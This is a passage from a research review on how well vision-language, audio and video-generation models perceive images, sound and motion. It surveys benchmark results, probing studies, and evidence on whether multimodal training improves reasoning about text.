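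Probes also get help that the model does not. Veikherman and colleagues' attribute probe used only patches inside a box that people had drawn around the object, and Shahgir and colleagues' probe used only the marked points. The model had to find these places itself. Fine-tuning is better evidence than a probe in this respect, since the model has to do the whole task. A small model learned to match squiggles from 1,000 examples, which suggests that the information was not very hard to extract.

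The boundary between seeing a detail and using it is unclear. Takishita and colleagues studied how LLaVA models identify parts of objects, such as a cat's ear, that are often unrecognisable without their surroundings. When they stopped the encoder from combining information between the part and the rest of the picture, the language model largely made up for this by combining the information itself. When they blocked it in both places, the part became much harder to identify. So when a probe finds a detail inside the language model, as Veikherman and colleagues' probe did, the language model may have worked it out from weaker clues.

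These findings about internal states all come from open models, most of them far smaller than the leading ones. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) found that open models scored 10% to 16% on questions written directly from images, while proprietary models scored 27% to 38%. The balance between the two kinds of failure could therefore differ in stronger models. In Shahgir and colleagues' tests, the gap between the probe and the written answer on squiggles fell from 45 points in Qwen3-VL-2B to 29 points in the 8B version, mainly because the larger model answered better. On points with names, the gap fell from 11 points to 3. If this continues at larger sizes, the leading models may already use most of what their encoders provide, and encoder loss would account for a larger share of their remaining errors.

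## Would more visual data fix these errors, or is a different design needed?

Developers have four main ways to reduce perceptual errors. They can train a model on the tasks it fails, give it a more detailed picture, let it work on the picture for longer with tools, or let it reason in images instead of words. If training on some visual tasks also improved performance on others, more data might be enough. If errors fell only when developers changed how a model takes in or works on a picture, that would suggest a different design is needed.

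### Practising the failed tasks

In BabyVision, Chen and colleagues collected another 1,400 puzzles of the same four broad kinds and used them to train Qwen3-VL-8B by reinforcement learning. The model attempted each puzzle ten times, and training reinforced the attempts that reached the right answer. After about three days on eight AI chips, its score on BabyVision had risen from 13.1% to 17.9%, still far below the adults' 94.1%.

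Its score for completing flat patterns rose from 23.3% to 45.0%, but counting clusters of shapes stayed at 20.4%. On the tracking tasks, such as mazes and tangled lines, its score fell from 10.8% to 9.6%, a difference of about one question. Chen and colleagues think this is because reinforcement learning mainly encourages longer reasoning in words, which does little to help a model follow a line. The reward also depended only on the final answer, so when a model switched lines at a crossing, the reward didn't show where the mistake was.

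Small models can learn much more from practice when the training targets one operation. Shahgir and colleagues trained a model to match squiggles using 1,000 pairs, and it then did better at matching mazes, faces and points on real objects. Those tasks all still involved matching, and Chen and colleagues' training covered all four kinds of puzzle in the test, so neither experiment shows whether practice improves a skill that the training left out.

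*Seeking in Space* (2026) comes closer to testing that. It tests models on spatial questions they can answer by moving through a scene and collecting views. Some of the models had extra training on spatial questions, but with images supplied to them rather than views they collected. Given the views from an ideal route, none of these specialised models scored more than one percentage point higher than with no views. Their training had apparently not taught them to combine what they saw along a route. The study tested existing models that differ in many ways, so its result is weaker evidence than an experiment that deliberately withheld one skill.

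### More detail in the input

If a model misses something because the input is too coarse, a finer input should help, as it did when Qwen3-VL-8B got more visual tokens for photographs with small objects. Sampling more frames also helped with video. On the 310 long-video tasks in *NexSight* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol scored 37.7% with 64 evenly spaced frames and 43.5% with 128. Two other models gained 5.2 and 2.3 points.

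When GPT-5.6 Sol could choose which parts of the video to inspect, it scored 54.5%, though the comparison isn't exact because the two methods had different budgets. *VABench* (2026) found something similar in tasks that involve placing and handling objects. It tested four models with camera views they chose themselves and with a broader set supplied automatically. All four did better when they chose their own views, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 did so in all 12 groups of tasks.

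Extra detail also takes more computation. Doubling an image's width and height quadruples the number of patches, most of which may be irrelevant to the question. A better encoder could keep more information without using more patches, but larger encoders of the usual kind helped with only two of the nine types of difference that Tong and colleagues studied. This suggests the encoder's training objective matters more than its size.

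### Do some tasks require looking again and again?

People see fine detail only near the centre of their gaze, so they inspect a crowded scene a piece at a time. Someone tracing a rope through a tangle looks at one stretch, guesses where it goes next and looks there to check. Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2026) argue in *An Exam for Active Observers* that such repeated looking is essential for many visual tasks and that current models do it badly.

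A vision-language model's encoder usually processes a picture once. As the language model writes, however, it can shift its attention from some visual tokens to others, which could work like a second look. Zhang and colleagues therefore tested what models do in practice, with a benchmark called ActiveVision. It has 17 tasks with five pictures each, or 85 questions:

- Five tasks require scanning the whole picture, for instance to count the separate loops in a tangle.
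- Five require following something step by step, such as a chain of arrows or a path through a maze.
- Seven require comparing fine details, such as finding every shape identical to a template.

The researchers used arbitrary positions, outlines and curves, which are hard to put into words, so that a model couldn't describe the picture once and then work from its description. A program drew each picture, which fixed the correct answer, and an image generator turned the drawing into a realistic scene. For example, tangled loops became ropes on driftwood.

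Three people answered all 85 questions and averaged 96.1%, taking about 34 seconds per question. Their scores suggest that the image generator rarely spoiled a picture by adding a loop or breaking a path. The best of six models, GPT-5.5, got nine questions right, or 10.6%, and scored zero on 11 of the 17 tasks. Claude Fable 5 got three right. With reasoning turned off, GPT-5.5 got two questions right with the pictures and two without them.

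These scores are probably out of date. The paper came out in July, before GPT-6 Astra, which is far better than earlier OpenAI models at tracing lines.

The models' mistakes only partly support Zhang and colleagues' explanation. In the counting tasks, models missed a larger share of the objects as the number grew, as expected if they did not scan the whole picture. But when they had to list the points or regions along a path in order, they usually went wrong within the first two steps. If the main problem were a failure to keep looking, they should have started correctly and made mistakes later. The early mistakes suggest that they could not find the start or make out the detail around it. A more detailed representation of the image might fix that without repeated looking.

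In *Visual serial processing deficits explain divergences in human and VLM reasoning* (2025), Budny, Ghods and colleagues tested a similar idea by timing people. They reasoned that a task takes people longer when they have to do more of it one step at a time. If models can't work through a picture in steps, they should do worst where people are slowest. The researchers used three kinds of task:

- find the one picture in six that breaks a geometric rule
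- count between one and eight shapes, some of them overlapping
- decide whether a rotated letter is the same as another or its mirror image

As predicted, the models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, tended to be less accurate where people took longer to respond. The correlation between people's response times and model accuracy was −0.73 for the 37 geometric rules and −0.88 for rotations of up to 90 degrees.

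Response times are an imperfect measure of step-by-step work, though, because people may also be slow when edges are hard to make out, and an encoder could have the same difficulty. An experiment with colour gives better evidence. When each overlapping shape had its own colour, the models counted more accurately, but people did not become significantly faster or more accurate. The models could presumably go through the shapes in words, as "the red one" and "the blue one", whereas people could already pick them out by looking.

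Budny and colleagues then gave models ways to work in steps. A model trained to reason in words scored 99.7% at counting separate, differently coloured shapes, but the training did not significantly improve its counting of overlapping shapes. OpenAI's o3, which could crop and rotate images, was almost perfect at rotation and counted all the separate shapes correctly. But it did no better than the original models at counting overlapping shapes, because no crop can isolate a shape that lies under another.

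If this diagnosis is right, fixing these errors may not require a new architecture. Budny and colleagues recommend reinforcement learning in which each step of a model's written reasoning refers to a particular place in the picture. They also cite Molmo, a model that got better at counting after it was trained to point at objects one by one. Both methods train an existing kind of model to look at the parts of a picture in sequence.

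### Longer reasoning, zooming and code

More reasoning did little for the models in ActiveVision. Raising GPT-5.5's effort from the lowest setting to the highest increased its score from 2.4% to 10.6%, but multiplied the cost per question nearly a hundredfold. Spending 31 times as much on Fable 5 brought no improvement. In two tasks that involved finding the differences between two pictures, GPT-5.5 missed 73% of the real differences with no reasoning. At medium effort and above, it missed all of them because it nearly always answered that nothing had changed.

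Rasheed and colleagues found that effort helped GPT-6 Astra more, but only on some tasks. With more effort, the model matched specialist software or earlier leading models at two-dimensional spatial reasoning and at locating objects in three dimensions. A model may recognise a chair at once but need more work to estimate its size, position and angle. The benefit levelled off for outlining objects as effort rose. The highest settings cost up to 13.22 times as much as the lowest, sometimes for only a small gain.

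Tools were a cheaper way to improve Astra's counting. The model marked each object with a point, then counted the points. For counting and reading text, runs with tools cost 4% to 20% more than runs without them. Rasheed and colleagues also describe using specialist models as tools, for example to outline objects before counting them or to estimate depth before comparing distances.

In ActiveVision, tools helped much more than reasoning did. Zhang and colleagues let three models write and run their own image-processing code. The table shows the share of all 85 questions each model got right, and how many of the 25 path-following questions it got right.

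| | All questions, no tools | All questions, with code | Paths, no tools | Paths, with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 10.6% | 37.6% | 1 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.4% | 24.7% | 0 of 25 | 3 of 25 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.5% | 50.6% | 0 of 25 | 10 of 25 |
| People | 96.1% | – | 25 of 25 | – |

Code helped most with comparing details, since a program can cut out a template and measure how well it fits elsewhere. It did not help GPT-5.5 with paths, and none of the three models correctly counted the loops in a tangle. Each question took 12 to 15 minutes and cost between $2.74 and $7.63.

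The remaining errors show that code cannot fully replace perception, because a model that perceives images poorly can write good code and still be unable to tell when the code has failed. In one maze, the program mistook a shadowed hedge for a corridor and drew a route through it. The model was shown the marked-up picture and accepted the route, though someone who could see the hedge would have noticed the problem at a glance.

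Zooming has a similar weakness, because a model has to know where to zoom. In *Seeking in Space*, the best proprietary models matched people when they received the views from an ideal route, and their main difficulty was collecting useful views for themselves. *3DHarnessBench* (2026) had models inspect an object and then write code to reproduce its shape. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped looking very early, but its reconstructions improved substantially when it received the views that Fable 5 had chosen. (This comparison used only ten objects.)

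Looking more often doesn't guarantee success either. In Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026), which tests models on questions about scientific images, Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 60% and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 59%, though Claude used its tools 3.6 times as often. Many of these questions need scientific knowledge, so the results are better evidence of how models use tools than of perception-rooted gaps.

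The software around a model can also help it remember what it has seen. *VISTA* (Kaiming He, 2026) describes a program that stores every picture from a game in its original form and lets the model call up old ones as it reasons. The program raised Claude Opus 5's score on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive games, from 40.68 to a perfect 100. It changed nothing inside Claude, so the model must already have been able to see and reason well enough to play the games. But the games test exploration and planning as well as vision, and the improvement does not show that the same memory would help a model count cats in a mirror.

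### Reasoning in pictures

The exact bend of a line is hard to put into words, so a model might do better to answer by drawing. Chen and colleagues gave image generators a drawing test, BabyVision-Gen, which adapts 280 of the BabyVision questions. Each generator had to draw on the original picture without altering it, for instance by circling the odd figure out or tracing a path through a maze.

Google's Nano Banana Pro was the best generator, scoring 18.3%, followed by GPT-Image-1.5 at 9.8% and Qwen-Image-Edit at 4.8%. Nano Banana Pro found the odd figure out 35.4% of the time. All three failed as completely at tracing tangled lines as at mazes, though drawing should help most with these tasks. The marking was strict because a path had to follow the reference solution's route, whereas a model answering in words can sometimes guess.

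The exact scores are uncertain. An AI judge marked the drawings and agreed with human markers on 96.1% of one set of Nano Banana Pro's answers. But the humans passed 26.8% of that set and the AI judge 25.0%, both well above the reported average.

These generators can draw a plausible picture without tracing a line correctly. A wrong mark can also cause errors in every later step. According to Singh and colleagues' summary, *MentisOculi* (2026) found that such accumulating errors limit models that alternate between writing and generating images.

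A model could avoid drawing by reasoning with internal visual states, the vectors it would form if it were looking at a helpful picture. *Machine Mental Imagery* (2025), which Singh and colleagues also describe, trains a model to produce the encoding of a helper image, such as a diagram with a line added, instead of the image itself. The model then doesn't have to get every pixel right. But training it requires suitable helper images, which are easy to make for a maze and much harder to make for a question about why a man stopped running.

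Singh and colleagues taught a model to form internal visual states for a drawing from the drawing's code. They changed only the training objective, not the architecture, and the model's scores on ordinary language tests barely moved. But the input was code containing exact coordinates, so the experiment does not show that internal visual states would help a model extract more from a photograph.

### What the gains of 2026 can tell us

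Chen and colleagues conclude that progress will probably require new architectures. They argue that current models translate a picture into language before reasoning about it and lose whatever language can't express. *Generalist Open-World Temporal Perception* (Sminchisescu, 2026) goes further and proposes a system that maintains a lasting internal record of a scene. The record would include the shapes, positions and identities of objects, and how certain the system was about each. The system would keep track of objects that had passed out of sight, and a description in words would be only one of its possible outputs. This is a position paper, and Sminchisescu says existing systems support only parts of the proposal.

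General-purpose models have improved quickly at several of these tasks since Chen and colleagues wrote in January, and the best can now follow most lines. In Andon Labs' *Blueprint-Bench 2*, models draw the floor plan of a flat from about 20 photographs. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 0.586, the same as people.

General-purpose models can learn at least some of the skills that seemed to need a new kind of system, but they may not have learned them from more data alone. In *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI attributes the model to years of research and heavy investment in pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment. That would be true whether the company had enlarged the model, replaced its encoder or trained it on synthetic mazes. The model's design is undisclosed and may already include some of the changes that critics ask for.

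GPT-6 Astra scored 56 points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol at tracing lines in HumanSightBench, and OpenAI probably changed more than the number of parameters, because size alone seems to help much less. Among the reasoning versions of Qwen3-VL, the model with 235 billion parameters scored 22.2% on BabyVision, less than eight points above the model with 4 billion, which scored 14.6%.

In Rasheed and colleagues' tests, Astra led the next-best model by 26.6 points at outlining objects in video and by 22.7 at locating the joints of a body, but by only 2.4 at counting. A general improvement in how the model processes images should have helped with all three, so the uneven gains look more like the effect of training for particular tasks. However, counting also had less room to improve, since the next-best model already scored 80.3%.

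Scores can also depend on the software around a model. ARC Prize, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, reports that Astra scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, and 99.9% with software that preserved its earlier reasoning. The lower-scoring run used the higher effort setting. Anyone who compared the 62.7% with another model's score under the software that preserved reasoning could mistake a difference in memory for a difference in perception or design.

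Researchers could separate the effects of data and design by training two models, one with a standard design and one with a new design, on the same visual tasks and testing both on skills left out of the training. If the standard model improved on those skills about as much as the new one, more data would look sufficient. Small open models would be enough for a first test, but only the companies that build the leading models could check whether the result holds at their scale.

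## Does training on images, video and audio improve abilities beyond seeing and hearing?

If text leaves out much of what the senses supply, also training a model on images, video and sound should give it more information about the world, and some of that information should help even with text-only tasks. The model should be better at following a written route, working out how described objects fit together and identifying what caused an accident. It shouldn't gain much on subjects that people write about at length, such as algebra.

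### A fair test

Comparing a vision-language model with the language model it came from is not enough to show that training on images helps. *Can LLMs See Without Pixels?* (2026) made this comparison using spatial questions written entirely in words. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 42.1% and its text-only parent scored 37.9%. In an older and larger pair, the vision-language model also scored higher, by about three points. But Qwen3-VL's extra training included text as well as images, so the images may not have caused the improvement.

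A fair test would train two models from scratch with the same design, computation and text, but include pictures for only one. Captions make this difficult because they add text to that model's training, and removing other text to make room for them still leaves the two models trained on different text. The best solution is to give both models the captions and blank out the pictures for one of them.

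In *More Than Seeing*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a pair of models at each of six sizes on 250 billion tokens of ordinary text and 75 billion tokens of captioned images and illustrated documents. One model in each pair received the images, while the other received a meaningless filler token in place of each piece of image. The models in the largest pair used three billion parameters for each token.

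The twin models had nearly the same average score on 15 general tests of language, knowledge, mathematics and coding. Their errors in predicting ordinary text never differed by more than about 0.13%. So training on pictures neither helped nor harmed general ability with text.

On spatial questions posed in words, however, the largest model trained with images averaged 44.3%, against 39.9% for the matching model trained without images. The table shows the first model's average advantage over the second during training.

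| Task, set entirely in words | Advantage from images (points) |
|---|---|
| Planning how to stack blocks in a given order | 5.2 |
| Following routes and mazes | 3.0 |
| Finding, describing or counting objects in a described scene | 2.9 |
| Spatial relations, geometry and physical common sense | each within 0.6 of zero |

This is the best evidence that training on images improves reasoning in words, but the effect is small compared with that of scale. The twins trained without images scored almost 25 points higher at the largest size than at the smallest. The advantage from images was also erratic. It was 3.6 points at the second-smallest size and about 1.2 at two larger sizes, and at one size the model trained without images did better. Wu and colleagues trained each model only once, so chance could account for some of these differences.

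The block-stacking errors suggest that the model with images hasn't learned from them how piles of objects work. It broke the rules in 882 answers, compared with 427 for the model without images, typically by trying to pick up a block that had another on top of it. The model without images more often gave a legal plan that stopped too soon. Longer plans offer more chances to break a rule, so the comparison isn't entirely fair to the model with images. Still, its advantage seems to come more from keeping track of how the blocks are arranged than from knowing what one can do with them.

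Blanking out the pictures may also have harmed the twin, because predicting descriptions of things it couldn't see could teach it to guess. An earlier paper from the same group, *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch*, avoids this problem by including models trained on text alone. Its largest text-only model scored 36.0% on a set of written mazes and maps, and the version with images scored 41.4%. But the text-only model had scored 40.3% shortly before the end of training. The paper describes an advantage that grows with model size, but the difference was nine points for models with 590 million parameters and less than half a point for those with 874 million.

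### Do the models use what they learned from pictures?

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, looked for the effect inside the models. They found the direction between the average vector for text and the average vector for images. They then gave the model text-only questions and removed the part of each internal vector that lay along this direction.

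In Chameleon-7B, a model trained on images and text together, this intervention cut accuracy by 27.6 points on a navigation task that asks whether a list of movements leads back to the starting point. Accuracy at evaluating logical expressions rose by 5.6 points. None of 101 random directions had a comparable effect. Nine of the ten models tested showed a similar pattern with this method, though in Qwen3-VL-8B accuracy on the navigation task barely changed and instead fell on questions about coloured objects.

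So these models use something connected with vision when they read about space, but that doesn't mean they reason better because of it. A model that relies on it would do worse if it were blocked, even if a model trained only on text could reason just as well.

It's also unclear how much of this structure came from images. Removing Chameleon's direction from LLaMA-7B, a text-only model, lowered its navigation score by only two points, but separately trained models can arrange their vectors differently, so a direction that matters in one may not matter in the other. In the text-only Qwen models on which Qwen3-VL is based, interventions of this kind already lowered scores on spatial tasks by about 19 to 34 points more than on logical ones. Text training apparently produced a good part of the structure that visual training later strengthened.

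Such benefits can also be narrow, since Singh and colleagues found none when models had to count shapes from drawing code.

### Which kinds of data help, and which compete?

Even if images improve spatial reasoning, they may take up capacity or computation that a model could have used for text. *Beyond Language Modeling* (Tong, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training one model on 520 billion tokens of text and others on the same amount of text plus as many tokens of visual data, then measuring how well each predicted text it had not seen.

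Adding video to the training data had little overall effect on text prediction. The model with video predicted ordinary web text slightly better than the text-only model did, and a less familiar collection of notes slightly worse. Adding captioned images made prediction worse on both. Tong and colleagues attribute this to the captions, because the kinds of caption that differed most from ordinary web text hurt prediction most.

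The video result is less impressive than it may sound, because the model trained with video had twice as many training tokens and only roughly matched the model without it on text. Its video also had only one frame per second, which is too few to show how a cup falls off a table. The comparison measured how well the models predicted text, not how well they reasoned about objects.

Training on text improved visual abilities more than training on visual data improved language abilities. When Tong and colleagues kept the amount of visual data fixed and added text, the model generated better images. Their models also answered questions about pictures better after training on 20 billion tokens of such questions and 80 billion tokens of general text than after training on 100 billion tokens of the questions alone. This fits Han and colleagues' evidence that models get some of their visual ability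 from training on text.

Whether images compete with text also depends on whether the comparison holds the amount of text or the amount of computation constant. *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* held the text constant, and the models trained with images did about as well on general text tests as those without, but training them took more computation. With the largest share of images, matching a text-only model's prediction of text took an estimated 17% more computation in total, so when computation is fixed, adding images does reduce a model's ability with text to some degree.

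A different kind of visual data did improve scientific reasoning. *Scalable Visual Pretraining for Language Intelligence* (2026) compared models further trained on images of document pages with models trained on text extracted from the same documents. The models trained on page images did better on text-only reasoning questions, and pages with a lot of structure helped most. This is probably because extraction damages things like equations and tables. That is a good reason to train on page images, but it has little to do with experience of the physical world.

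Commercial models don't show a general benefit either. The *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) compares Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus, which takes in images, video and sound, with what its developers call its text-only counterpart. Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus scored slightly lower on 10 of 12 text tests, including one of graduate-level science questions (83.9 to 85.9). The previous generation also scored close to its text-only counterpart on the same kind of questions (69.6 to 70.4), according to the *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025).

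*Multimodal Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025) notes that adding vision to an already trained language model tends to lower its scores on text. In the paper's experiments with Basque, mixing some plain text into the visual training reduced the drop.

### What a scaling law can tell us

A scaling law describes how a model's loss, which measures its prediction errors, falls as developers use more computation. In its simplest form,

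$$L = a\,C^{-k},$$

where *L* is the loss, *C* is the amount of computation, and *a* and *k* are numbers estimated from many training runs. A larger *k* means faster improvement.

In *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models*, Mustafa Shukor and colleagues trained 457 models on mixtures of captioned images, illustrated documents and plain text. Averaged over these three kinds of data, *k* was 0.049, so ten times as much computation multiplies the loss by 10<sup>−0.049</sup>, or 0.893. GPT-3, which learned from text alone, improved at almost the same rate. Its *k* was 0.048, so the same increase in computation multiplies its loss by 0.895.

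Models that train on images thus improve at about the usual rate on average, but ten times the computation cuts their loss by 13% on captions and only 9% on plain text. The comparison with GPT-3 is loose because the models trained on different data. Every mixture contained images, so the study can't show whether the images helped, competed with the text or made no difference.

Wu and colleagues' paired models are more informative here. As computation grew about 24-fold, the advantage images gave in predicting text from captions and illustrated documents rose from about 3.4% to 8.1%. The advantage in predicting plain text stayed at roughly zero throughout the experiment.

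### Learning from as little as a child

Images may add little to these models because they have already trained on so much text. A child hears far fewer words and sees the things people are talking about, so images might help more when text is scarce.

In a 2024 paper in *Science*, Wai Keen Vong and colleagues trained a small model on 61 hours of video from a camera that one child wore between the ages of about six months and two years. The model learned through contrastive training to match video frames with what adults were saying at the time. Given a word such as "ball" and four pictures, it chose the right picture about 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. This showed that it had learned what some words refer to. But the test needed pictures, so it didn't show that seeing had improved the model's language. Other researchers have since collected BabyView, a much larger set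 of recordings from many children.

The BabyLM challenge, a contest to train language models on at most 100 million words, tests language more directly. In 2024 its organisers added a track for models that also learn from images and offered entrants a dataset that was half plain text and half captioned images (*The 2nd BabyLM Challenge*, 2024). *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) reports that no entry in that track beat the organisers' baseline models.

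Hotta, Kobashi and colleagues (2026), in *Loop Before You Leap*, investigated why images had been such a disappointment. They used a test in which a model should prefer a grammatical sentence to an ungrammatical one. For one of their two designs, they separated the effect of the captions from that of the pictures:

| Training data | Grammar score |
|---|---|
| 100 million words of plain text | 76.2% |
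| Half plain text, half captions, without the pictures | 70.5% |
| Half plain text, half captions, with the pictures | 72.3% |

Most of the harm evidently came from replacing varied text with captions, and the pictures may have offset a little of it. The gain with pictures, nearly two points, appeared in all three training runs, but with so few runs the true effect could range from a small loss to a gain of five points.

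The models learned from the pictures. When Hotta and colleagues swapped the pictures around, the models became worse at predicting almost every caption. But on a separate test of knowledge about the world, models trained with pictures and captions did no better than those trained on plain text. The experiment gave the models limited visual information, since it reduced each picture to a single vector. A model may gain little from a picture if it can't tell which part of the scene a word refers to.

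### Do audio models hear, or do they mostly recognise words?

A transcript records the words of a conversation but not the speakers' pitch and rhythm, the direction their voices came from or the background sounds. According to the grounding argument, these are the things a model needs to hear directly. But a model can train on a lot of audio and still not learn them if the training mainly rewards it for getting the words right.

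*RAIL* (2026) found signs of this in a test of 26 audio models. The models did much better on tasks where knowledge of language could help, such as recognising distorted speech, than on tasks that depended on the sound itself, such as naming a musical pitch, following a rhythm or picking out the individual sounds of speech. The pattern held for 18 of the 26. Similarly, the vision-language models could match stars, because stars have a name, but could not match squiggles.

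*RAIL* attributes the pattern to training that favours text, but the audio encoder matters too. The best model at picking out speech sounds was Step-Audio-2-mini, whose encoder derives from Whisper, which OpenAI trained to transcribe speech. Transcription depends on fine distinctions between speech sounds, so an encoder trained for it needs to preserve them. It has much less need to preserve the exact pitch of a note, which seldom changes the transcript. Similarly, image encoders trained on captions ignore fence posts because these seldom affect the caption.

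People locate a sound largely from small differences in its timing and loudness at their two ears. Whisper mixes a recording down to one channel before processing it, which removes those differences, and later training can't restore them. Of the models tested in *RAIL*, Gemini 3.1 Pro did best at both rhythm and locating sounds, but it may still be poor at both.

When sounds overlap, a model has to separate the sources as well as recognise them. *PitchBench* (2026) can show where a model goes wrong. Its 28 tasks progress from single tones to pitches within a sequence, and then to following one melody while others play. A model that can name single notes but can't follow the melody has trouble separating sounds, while one that fails on single notes has a more basic problem.

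These results don't show that training on audio improves a model's reasoning in words. The matched experiments described above used images or video. The closest evidence for audio comes from the Qwen models, which showed no obvious improvement on text from audio training.

### How much sensory data is there?

Tong and colleagues argue that good text is running out while huge amounts of video remain unused. In *Will We Run Out of Data?* (2024), Pablo Villalobos and colleagues, working with the research group Epoch AI, estimated that the indexed web holds about 510 trillion tokens of text. They put the internet's images at about 300 trillion tokens and its video at 1,350 trillion, together a little over three times as much as the text.

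The size of that advantage depends on the method for converting pictures into tokens. For example, switching from Gemma 3's method to Qwen3-VL's would roughly triple the token count for the same pictures.

Transcribing speech would do little to relieve a shortage of training text. YouTube receives 500 hours of new video a minute, or about 260 million hours a year. If someone talked throughout at 150 words a minute, a year's transcripts would contain about 2.4 trillion words, less than 1% of the text on the indexed web. Any large benefit from training on audio would therefore have to come from information in the sound that transcripts leave out.

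Larger models may also need disproportionately more visual data. Tong and colleagues estimate that the ideal ratio of visual data to text is 14 times as high for a standard model with 100 billion parameters as for one with one billion, and 51 times as high at a trillion. They extrapolated this from much smaller models and measured success at generating images, so the ratio for answering questions could be quite different. They also found that a design that uses only some of its parameters for each token narrows this difference between vision and text.

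More data will help only if they contain what the model lacks. *What's Missing in Vision-Language Models?* (2025) searched 415,795 captions from a widely used collection of photographs for wording about causes and found it in 53. A caption might say that a man is standing beside a broken window, but it will rarely say that his ball broke it, and the photograph can't show the window breaking. More captions like these would teach a model many names for things but very little about what causes events.

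## What do video generators learn about how objects behave?

A video of a window breaking shows the ball in the frames just before the glass breaks, which the photograph and caption leave out. Video generators such as OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo train on large collections of clips, then make new ones from a written prompt, a starting picture or both. Developers don't program the laws of motion into them. If the generators learn those laws from the clips, ordinary internet video could supply much of the physical knowledge that text lacks.

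### How a diffusion video model works

The best generators mostly use diffusion or a close relative called flow matching, according to Mei and colleagues. The model learns to remove noise from real clips, and can then turn pure noise into a new clip. In the version that *World Models Need a Physical Registry* (2026) describes, training repeats four steps:

1. A separate network compresses a real clip into a smaller array of numbers, $X_0$, from which it can rebuild the frames.
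2. The training program picks a random number *t* between 0 and 1 and mixes the clip with random noise, $\epsilon$, to get $X_t=(1-t)X_0+t\epsilon$.
3. The generator receives the mixture, *t* and a condition *c*, such as the first frame and a prompt. It predicts the difference between the noise and the clip, $\epsilon-X_0$.
4. Training adjusts the generator to reduce the squared error of that prediction, $\lVert V_\theta(X_t,t,c)-(\epsilon-X_0)\rVert^2$, where $V_\theta$ is what it predicted.

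To make a new video, the generator starts from pure noise, where *t* is 1. It predicts the difference, subtracts a small fraction of it (a fiftieth, if there are 50 steps) and repeats until *t* reaches 0. The other network then turns the result into frames. Most designs generate all the frames together, and different starting noise produces a different video. Many generators also make each prediction twice, with and without the prompt, and exaggerate the gap between the two so that the video follows the prompt more closely.

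In pixel generation, a video generator learns from video by producing the frames. Compression reduces the computation required, but the generator still has to account for how everything in the frame looks.

### Why predicting frames might teach physics

*Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (Motamed, Culp and colleagues, 2025) presents arguments on both sides of its title question. Supporters say that a model can't keep predicting videos well without learning how objects move, that things fall and that juice colours water. They point out that language models learned grammar by predicting words. Sceptics reply that a model can make realistic videos by copying common patterns. They add that a model trained only on video can't intervene in the world, as a child does by dropping a toy, so it has trouble telling causes from things that merely happen together.

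The training procedure partly supports both sides. When *t* is close to 1, the mixture contains almost no information about the clip. If the first frame shows a ball just past the edge of a table, the generator can reduce its error only by predicting where the ball is likely to go. When *t* is close to 0, the ball is already visible in every frame, and the generator only has to clean up the picture. The error also weights every number in the compressed clip equally, so a ball that fills 1% of the frame makes up only about 1% of what the generator has to predict.

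### What Veo 3 did without special training

Some of the best evidence for the supporters comes from Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind. In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, they gave Veo 3 a starting picture and an instruction and examined 18,384 of the resulting videos. Veo 3 could do many things that it had not trained for:

- **Mazes:** A red circle had to slide to a green one without crossing a wall. Veo 3 solved 78% of the 5×5 mazes within ten tries, and its predecessor, Veo 2, solved 14%.
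- **Separating objects:** Veo 3 had to line up all the animals in a picture on a white background. It showed the right number within ten tries in up to 93% of cases, while Veo 2 did about as well as chance.
- **Finding edges:** Veo 3 scored 0.77 at outlining the objects in a photograph, again taking the best of ten tries. The best specialist software scored 0.90.

Allowing ten tries makes a model look better, as HumanSightBench's three tries do, and a 14% chance of success on each try could be enough to solve 78% of the mazes. Google's Nano Banana, an image editor, matched or beat Veo 3 on rectangular mazes but failed completely on irregular ones. Google's service has a language model rewrite each prompt before it reaches the generator, so the researchers checked that Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't reliably solve the mazes from the picture alone.

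These tasks test vision and planning more than physics. Veo 3 also made believable videos of objects burning, floating and falling through air, but the researchers judged a dozen videos per task themselves and left measuring physics to existing benchmarks.

A larger test suggests that such puzzles are still hard. *VR-JEPA* (Ma, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) used 100 automatically marked visual reasoning tasks, half of them from families absent from the benchmark's training set. The open generator Wan 2.2 succeeded 50.3% of the time after extra training on similar puzzles. Adding a second model to predict how the scene should change raised this to 56.0%.

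### Simple motion inside and outside the training range

A generator that has learned a law of motion should be able to apply it at speeds absent from its training data. In *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) tested this with very simple videos. In one experiment, a ball crossed the screen at a constant speed.

The researchers trained diffusion models from scratch on up to 3 million simulated clips of 32 frames each, with the ball's speed and size drawn from a fixed range. At test time, a model received the first three frames, which were enough to work out the speed, and generated the rest. A program then located the ball in each frame, calculated its speed and compared this with the true speed. The program's measurements were off by 0.010 even on perfect videos, so no model could be expected to do better.

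Within the training range, the smallest model had an error of 0.022 after training on 30,000 clips. A model with 310 million parameters, trained on 3 million clips, had an error of 0.012, which is almost perfect. Outside the range, its error was 0.427, about 36 times as large. More data did not reliably reduce the error outside the range. For a medium-sized model, it was 0.433 with 30,000 clips, 0.328 with 300,000 and 0.358 with 3 million. An even larger model did no better.

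In further experiments, Kang and colleagues trained a model only on fast balls and then showed it a slow one. Instead of applying the law, the model tended to speed the ball up. When the training clips included mirror images, so that balls moved in both directions, a slow ball sometimes reversed direction. Another model, trained on red balls and blue squares, turned red squares into balls and blue balls into squares in all 1,400 test cases.

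Kang and colleagues conclude that the models imitate the most similar training example, matching colour first, then size, speed and shape. This describes the models' behaviour well, but the researchers did not look inside the models to see how it arose.

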